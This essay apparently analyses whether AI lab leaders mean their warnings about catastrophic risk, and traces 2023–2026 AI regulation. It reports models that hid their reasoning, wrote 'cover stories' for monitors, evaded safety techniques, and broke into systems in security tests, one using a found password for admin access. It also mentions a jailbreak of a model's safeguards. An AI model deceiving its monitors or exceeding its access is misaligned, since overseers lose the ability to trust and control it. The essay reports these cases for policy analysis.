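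Basu describes Obama's urging as private, but Obama's office gave out a transcript, so he presumably didn't mind it becoming public. Its effect is hard to detect because, although Jeffries agreed that strong action was needed, congressional Democrats were already alarmed by the Anthropic resignation and had a meeting planned. Obama also spoke more about priorities than about the likelihood of a catastrophe, and a party can put AI at the top of its programme without any of its members thinking a catastrophe has become more likely.

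Public concern about AI gave both parties a reason to act. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that this concern was bipartisan and saw "real potential rewards to either party" that could convince the public it had the right approach. Much of the concern was about jobs and data centres, and campaigners have tried to connect these issues to larger dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose participants recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. The first took place on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The most effective argument for safety rules started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the attack, and finally discussed catastrophe. It worked with conservatives and liberals of both sexes, though focus groups are too small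 to show how many voters would agree.

Some politicians now make the same connection. On 7 December Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on both advanced AI development and data centre construction (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She narrowly beat Rogers for the state's other Senate seat in 2024 and doesn't face re-election until 2030, so she had less immediate need than he did to please voters. But her complaint that Republicans "had their shot" and did nothing is also an ordinary party message. Slotkin and Rogers, rivals from opposite parties, came to favour slowing AI within three months of each other. The evidence may have persuaded them both, or they may both be responding to Michigan voters.

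### Experiments on persuasion

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 are often useful in arguments about what makes people fear AI, but neither sampled political elites.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, before and after Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him, and the audience then asked questions. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard least about the subject moved most:

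| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% in the last row is two people. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. And the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it started out far more worried than AI researchers are. The study still makes it plausible that an hour of argument can shift a newcomer's views, at least until the next morning. Many heads of government are presumably newcomers,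 so who briefs them first may matter a good deal.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew more about safety research tended to worry more. One concept in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as not being switched off. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

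Reading about instrumental convergence might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. About ten of the experts were safety researchers, who know the terms and are professionally concerned with the risks, and they could have produced much of the correlation. Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None produced a significant change in their beliefs. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 per reading, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

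The best experiment on politicians measured their attention rather than their beliefs. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI, randomly assigning each legislator one of six versions (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some versions contained expert information and others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error. A comparison group received only basic information about the sending organisation. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34% (Schiff 2023), a difference too small to favour either.

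Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for an online seminar. If 5% of the comparison group did so, a 34% increase would bring the figure to only 6.7%. The stories also weren't about extinction. Still, the result fits what happened in 2026, when one vivid attack that did little damage got more attention from Congress than years of technical papers.

At little cost, ControlAI could run the missing experiment on whether its briefings change lawmakers' minds. It could list 200 lawmakers who have agreed to a briefing, brief a random half, and then ask all 200 to estimate the risk before briefing the rest. Any difference between the halves beyond chance would be due to the briefing.

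Outside AI, Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly gave state legislators research on pending bills. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents his work as grounds for optimism about how lawmakers decide. It also reports that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, colleagues who usually sponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects, apparently because the new members now know more about those subjects. If the same is true of AI policy, briefing one committee member well could move more votes than briefing a dozen others, and misleading that member could do as much harm.

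## Whether leaders say in private what they say in public

A briefing on AI is of little use to a legislator if the person giving it doesn't believe it. Outsiders can judge a chief executive's sincerity only indirectly, by comparing his speeches with what he says in closed meetings, legal documents and old emails, and with what he does when caution means giving something up. The best-documented closed meetings took place at the White House in September 2026.

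### A dinner, a lunch and an accord

Anthropic's Dario Amodei missed President Donald Trump's state dinner for Xi Jinping because of a scheduling conflict. Sam Altman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and other technology leaders attended. Trump then personally invited Amodei to a private dinner, according to an unnamed source in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Anthropic had first discussed such a meeting months earlier. An unnamed senior official told Curi and Caputo that some people had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

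Trump and Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had dinner on Sunday 27 September, two days after an appeals court ruled against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Hours before the dinner, Trump said of AI that he was for "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let’s go and let’s win*). ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026) records that Trump himself told reporters about the 10 p.m. dinner, so this detail doesn't depend on anonymous sources. It was their first one-on-one meeting, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Goddard (2026), *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*. Amodei declined to discuss it afterwards (Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*), and it isn't publicly known whether he repeated his warnings to the president.

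On Tuesday 29 September, about two dozen chief executives had lunch with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson in the East Room. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the discussions from unnamed sources. According to a Chinese news site's summary of the Journal's report, 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), Amodei raised his safety concerns over lunch. Mark Zuckerberg replied that the best way to address them was for the whole industry to put a set of principles into practice. A smaller group then went to the Roosevelt Room to settle the wording with White House aides. There, Jensen Huang and other executives asked Amodei why he spoke in such extreme terms in public. Some of the Journal's sources said he replied that it was important to be honest with the public about what the models can do and not to play down the risks.

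If this account is right, Amodei told an unfriendly room roughly what he tells his readers. Huang was consistent too, since he dismisses the same warnings in public. His question doesn't show whether he thought Amodei was wrong or just bad for business. Everyone present knew that somebody might talk to a reporter, as several people did, so the exchange is weaker evidence of their private views than a diary would be. The clearest gap between private and public behaviour came soon afterwards, when the same executives gathered around Trump outside to present the industry as united.

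Trump published the resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with its signatures, so anyone can check what it contains. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company building frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems in ways nobody intended.
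2. A team inside the company that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor who also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk signed. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, on a day when Altman was presenting new products in California. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft signed the voluntary Paris Call six weeks later, so it doesn't seem to object to voluntary promises in general.

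Gold's original story cited a single source for the claim that Zuckerberg drafted the accord, but the evidence is now stronger. Stan reports that two more sources confirmed it, and that Politico then found five people who described him as the chief architect. Two of those five said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

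The accord sets no penalties or deadlines, and companies that write their own rules will rarely choose painful ones. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Amodei wants a law to follow it, while David Sacks wrote that the companies were already "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported. The executives' signatures reveal very little about what they believe, because an executive would sign whether they feared a catastrophe and thought the accord was better than nothing, or only wanted to avoid regulation and thought it might help.

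### The closed meetings of 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House on 4 May 2023. On his way in, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that AI would be a challenge "but it's one I think we can handle" (AFP's *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023)). Twelve days later he told senators that it could go "quite wrong", and by the end of the month he had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. These remarks don't contradict each other, but Altman was noticeably calmer with reporters than with the people who could regulate him. President Joe Biden dropped in on the private meeting and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", and the White House then posted a video of the remark.

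That autumn Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums in the Senate. At the first, every technology leader raised a hand in favor of regulation. One of the last, in December, dealt with doomsday scenarios. Participants also submitted written statements, which Schumer's office published. The forums therefore mostly show what executives were willing to tell a room full of legislators, which differs little from public testimony.

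### What Anthropic told investors

A company has more reason to be accurate with shareholders than with reporters, because shareholders can sue over what it tells them. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers can claim damages if such a document misstates or omits something important.

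Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out some unusual admissions:

- AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and people inside Anthropic share this concern.
- Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including research on safety. If a model were misaligned, it could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models.
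- Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. The company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- A catastrophic incident could cost more than any one insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond the tasks it gave them.

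The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its rivals, but that the company would now have to put its beliefs in a legal document. This is partly right, because the law penalises companies that deceive investors. But the law also encourages gloomy warnings, since a shareholder who was warned about a disaster will find it harder to sue over one. Lawyers therefore list almost everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400. Anthropic's lawyers might have included extinction even if the company's leaders thought the chance was tiny.

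Other companies had the same incentive and didn't go as far. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, began warning its shareholders in early 2019 that AI could raise ethical and legal problems that might damage its brands. Four years later, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed the statement on extinction, a far more serious risk than the brand damage in Alphabet's 2019 warning.

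Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays the danger down "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that his own estimate was above 10% within the decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The prospectus's phrase "could pose" is much weaker, since it would also fit a one-in-a-million chance. On this reading, Anthropic sounded more worried when addressing the public than when selling shares, although its lawyers had good reason to overstate the risks to investors.

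In its prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that its models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to slow that process down. These positions are consistent, because the law he wants would slow the rivals too, but the prospectus shows how much Anthropic believes it would lose by slowing down alone.

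In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers the dangers to investors in great detail but the dangers to everyone else only briefly. This is a fair complaint about the law, which requires a company to warn people who buy its shares but not people its product might harm.

### Old messages between OpenAI's founders

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission as a non-profit, and the dispute made public years of private messages between its founders. These messages are some of the best evidence of whether leaders mean what they say, because the founders presumably didn't expect the public to read them. The earliest also date from before OpenAI had a product to sell.

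Altman told Musk in a May 2015 email that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was almost certainly no. In the same email he suggested beating Google to it. Three months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His public and private views matched at a time when he ran a startup investment firm and had no AI company to promote. This makes it hard to argue that he invented the fear to market ChatGPT, which came out more than seven years later.

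The founders' fears also affected a negotiation in which they had something to lose. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person controls AI as capable as humans, so they opposed a company structure that could have given Musk that much control. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a non-profit.

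In the same year, Brockman asked himself in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This doesn't show that he was lying about dictatorship, because he could fear what someone else might do with AI and also want to get rich. Running a leading lab offered a way to act on both motives.

The messages do show a gap between public and private statements on another subject, the sharing of research. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to share its research. A few weeks later Sutskever wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything in the meantime was good for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI and Musk's lawyers each published the messages that suited them, so the collection isn't a fair sample of what the founders thought.

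### Lobbying

A leader who asks for regulation in general can still lobby against a particular law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an AI licensing agency. The next month Time revealed that in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm. The company said such rules should come from the federal government.

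An executive who fears a catastrophe might still oppose a badly written bill, and a single federal law would have some advantages over fifty state ones. But a company gives up nothing by supporting a federal law that Congress is unlikely to pass, while SB 1047 got as far as the governor, who vetoed it. Anthropic's record on the bill is better, but imperfect. It first asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

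Anthropic gave $20 million to the pro-regulation side in the 2026 elections. That is a larger sacrifice than a speech, but it is weak evidence that the company's leaders fear a catastrophe, since companies often spend money to get rules that suit them.

### What the delays cost

Whether a cautious act counts as a costly signal depends on what the company gets in return. Suppose a cautious act costs a company *C*, and looking careful brings it benefits worth *G*, such as goodwill, recruits and friendlier regulators. A company that privately thinks the danger is nonsense will act only if *C* is less than *G*. A company that fears the danger also gains *V*, the value it places on making a catastrophe less likely, so it will act whenever *C* is less than *G* + *V*. The act is therefore evidence of private fear only if it costs more than *G*, because both companies would act if it cost less.

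On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and calls it "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half of Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models to safety work. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

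These steps were probably expensive, but the benefits may have been larger. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 1% rise from there would be worth about $17.5 billion to its shareholders. That is more than the company's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. The shares were less than two weeks old and may have risen for other reasons, but the delay didn't visibly hurt the owners. A company with no fear of catastrophe might therefore have made the same choice.

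Amodei wanted the time partly to improve the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that cared only about profit would also want to protect them, because a thief who copied them would have Anthropic's most valuable product.

The timing of the delay further weakens it as evidence of Amodei's private views. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Announcing it before the sale would have risked lowering the price of the shares. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, including a new flagship released in November.

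OpenAI appears to have given up less through its delays. The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) reported in September that the company had postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. By mid-November OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had not held back its most capable models for long.

Altman also put off OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would mean selling around 2% of the company. Staying private also lets OpenAI put off writing its own prospectus, with a section on how its products might go wrong. Basu adds that on the day of the White House lunch, the New York Times reported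 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in February, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. It lost its business with the federal government, and it later told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. A company probably wouldn't choose this fight purely for publicity, even if some customers admired the refusal. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Amodei means what he says about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It is much weaker evidence that he means what he says about extinction, because a person could object strongly to both uses and still think that AI will never escape control.

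### Employees who fear the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

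The employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us".

Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at either company, and worried employees are more likely than others to speak to a reporter. But more than 1,100 AI company employees had already signed the open letter about pacing in July, so the concern isn't limited to a few. Those who speak out also have something to lose. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026)), left about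 ten weeks before the largest initial public offering on record, and few executives did anything in 2026 that cost them as much.

Trump and Sacks suspect that the labs' leaders exaggerate the danger. The employees' accounts suggest that the leaders may instead describe less danger than their own staff believe exists. An executive could honestly disagree with worried staff, perhaps because he thinks more about what rivals would do if his company stopped. But if the danger were mainly a marketing story, the people who test the models would be the first to know and would have little reason to be frightened.

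### Telling belief from interest

Leaders' sincere beliefs often align with their self-interest, partly because of who starts these companies. A person who thinks AI will transform the world, for better or worse, is more likely to found an AI lab than one who thinks it is a fad. Once founders have money at stake, they can come to favor conclusions that suit their interests without noticing why.

Lab leaders claim that AI is dangerous, that their own company should build it anyway, and that a particular law is the right response. Altman's emails suggest that he believed the first claim before he could profit from it. The other two deserve more suspicion because each would help the leader's own company if people accepted it, and someone who sincerely believes AI is dangerous can still deceive himself about who should be in charge of it.

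In some situations belief and interest would lead to different behaviour:

| Situation | A leader who mainly fears a catastrophe | A leader who mainly finds the warning useful |
|---|---|---|
| The company falls behind its rivals | Still wants a law that slows every lab | Loses interest in a law that would keep it behind |
| A bill would burden the company more than its competitors | Supports it if it reduces the danger enough | Asks for an exemption |
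| A finished model fails a safety test just before a rival's launch | Holds the model back and publishes the result | Finds a reason to change the test |
| A court obtains the board's papers | The estimates of risk match the speeches | The estimates are much lower |

Anthropic's leaders could not easily blame shareholders for a bad choice, such as releasing a model that the company's own tests suggest is unsafe. According to the prospectus, the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Delaware law also requires the company to balance profit against its stated purpose of benefiting humanity.

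Leaders who dismiss the danger should face a similar test. Huang and Zuckerberg seem to have said the same thing in private as in public, but optimism benefits them by helping them sell chips and avoid rules. One way to test their confidence would be to ask them to accept full legal liability for any catastrophe their products contribute to. If the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is one in a million each year, the expected cost of this promise is $1 million a year, which is negligible for companies of their size. If the chance is 1%, it is $10 billion a year. A chief executive who calls the danger science fiction but refuses to accept liability would give some indication that he thinks the chance is closer to 1%.

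## How these views have shaped regulation

Since 2023, several lawmakers have regulated companies without first deciding whether their chief executives mean what they say about catastrophic risk. Fear of an AI catastrophe has led to a federal order that lasted less than 15 months, two state disclosure laws, a set of duties in the European Union, and a series of contradictory White House decisions in 2026. Most of the American measures lost their strongest provisions.

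### Rules proposed before 2026

| Measure | Stated fear | Main proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Weapons, hacking, and AI that evades human control | Developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government | Donald Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Safety plans, audits, a way to shut a model down, and lawsuits by the state | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
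| Federal ban on state AI rules, 2025 | A patchwork of state laws that slows American companies | States stop enforcing their own AI rules for up to ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Large labs publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it without that prohibition; it takes effect in January 2027 |
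| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Developers test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president make demands of industry. Microsoft welcomed the order, while the trade group NetChoice called it red tape. The leading labs had already promised the White House they would test their models, so the order mostly made them report work they were doing anyway. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but hadn't finished it when Trump repealed the order, hours after returning to office. The government's AI testing institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models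 that companies choose to share.

Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own AI company. The amendments that won over Anthropic removed a proposed state agency and the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before any harm had happened. Newsom vetoed the amended bill, arguing that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair point about thresholds, but it probably wasn't his main reason, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also covers only the largest models.

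SB 53 kept the disclosure part of the earlier bill. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, dropped a requirement for outside audits before the final vote, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. In New York, Hochul negotiated a version of the RAISE Act that was much closer to SB 53 than to the text the legislature had passed. She also cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

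These fines are small relative to developers' sales. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, and New York's $3 million equals about 24 minutes. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of sales.

Of these rules, the EU's are the strictest to have taken effect. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral, but failed. A code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show compliance, lists the main dangers as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral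 signed it. Meta refused but is still bound by the law.

New models have had to comply with the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers, or to have a model withdrawn from the market, on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, but did not propose changing these dates.

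### The ban that the Senate rejected

The failure of a proposed ban on state AI rules is the clearest defeat for the large companies. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly pressed for the ban, and the House passed a ten-year version. Dario Amodei opposed it as too blunt. A compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from a budget bill.

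The margin of the vote to remove the ban is poor evidence that senators feared a catastrophe. The ban's opponents talked mainly about children's safety, AI copying musicians' voices, and states' rights. Some of its supporters, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost.

After another attempt failed that autumn, Trump acted alone on 11 December 2025, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Bloomberg's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for this for months. But a president can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

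The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Meanwhile, Semafor reports that the White House privately approved OpenAI's seeking new rules in the states.

### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the White House fear that hackers could use such a model to attack banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

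The order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May was much milder. It would have let labs choose whether to give national security agencies up to 90 days with a powerful model before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony when Trump called it off.

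David Sacks had indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose Trump's AI executive order, but he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump spoke with Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, just before the reversal. Musk denied killing the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

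On 2 June he signed a revised version without a ceremony. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the two notable changes were that the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30 and that the commerce secretary joined the officials involved. Some in the industry had wanted a maximum of 14 days.

CyberScoop reported that Sacks called the shorter, 30-day review period "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying a release. A lab can probably fit a 30-day review into the testing it does anyway. A 90-day review would last about as long as one American lab's whole lead over the next, if Amodei is right that these labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

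The order is also narrow. It told agencies to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days and to use it to decide which models qualify for review, according to the law firm DWT (2026). A model that was dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen might never qualify.

Politico called the cut to 30 days the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). But WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* counts the signing as a victory for Wiles, who revived the proposal with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent despite Sacks's resistance. Both accounts seem right, since the officials who feared Mythos got an order, but a weaker one than the version executives had objected to.

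Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the result. Democratic senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to an AP report in Newsday (2026).

### Two Anthropic models taken off the market

The June order says it creates no licensing or approval requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said this forced it to switch both models off for everyone.

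Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep ordinary users from the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model it was built on. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one instance, and that similar help was available from models already on sale, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. It argued that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". These details come from *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

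Two days before the directive, Amodei had published his proposal to let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic said it still wanted the government to have this power, but within a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic, saying that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if a company describes its product as a munition.

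The trade site Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the original concern to reviewers at the National Security Agency and executives at Amazon. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so its motives are hard to guess. Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security, and the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

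The 18-day ban is the only case here in which the US government stopped the sale of a frontier model. Officials imposed the ban without a new law, a published test or a hearing. The government treated OpenAI more leniently. DW reported that it asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first.

### An unpublished framework and an industry watchdog

The 2 June order gave agencies until 1 August to write the framework for reviewing new models. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to go over a draft. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

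Keeping the hacking tests themselves secret makes some sense, since a developer who knew them could train a model to fail them and so escape review. But this doesn't explain hiding who runs the tests or what happens to a model that looks dangerous. Outsiders currently can't tell whether a lab has followed the framework.

Both leading labs had complained that the government's interventions in June were excessive. In July, Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) says that the plan was meant to please banks worried about hacking and labs frustrated by inconsistent decisions, and that it would give both groups a larger role in setting standards.

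The proposed AI regulator was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Demis Hassabis had just published a similar plan for a body with a board of technical experts, industry funding and federal supervision. Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Musk all praised his plan. That month CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator of this kind.

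Industry money would let such a body pay for expert staff and computing power that a government agency might struggle to afford, but the danger is that it would depend on the companies it judged. Steele (2026) draws on financial regulation in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* to argue that such bodies can do a limited job, but that public oversight has to come first. Finra has two advantages that a voluntary AI body would lack. The SEC can overrule it, and most brokers can't do business without joining.

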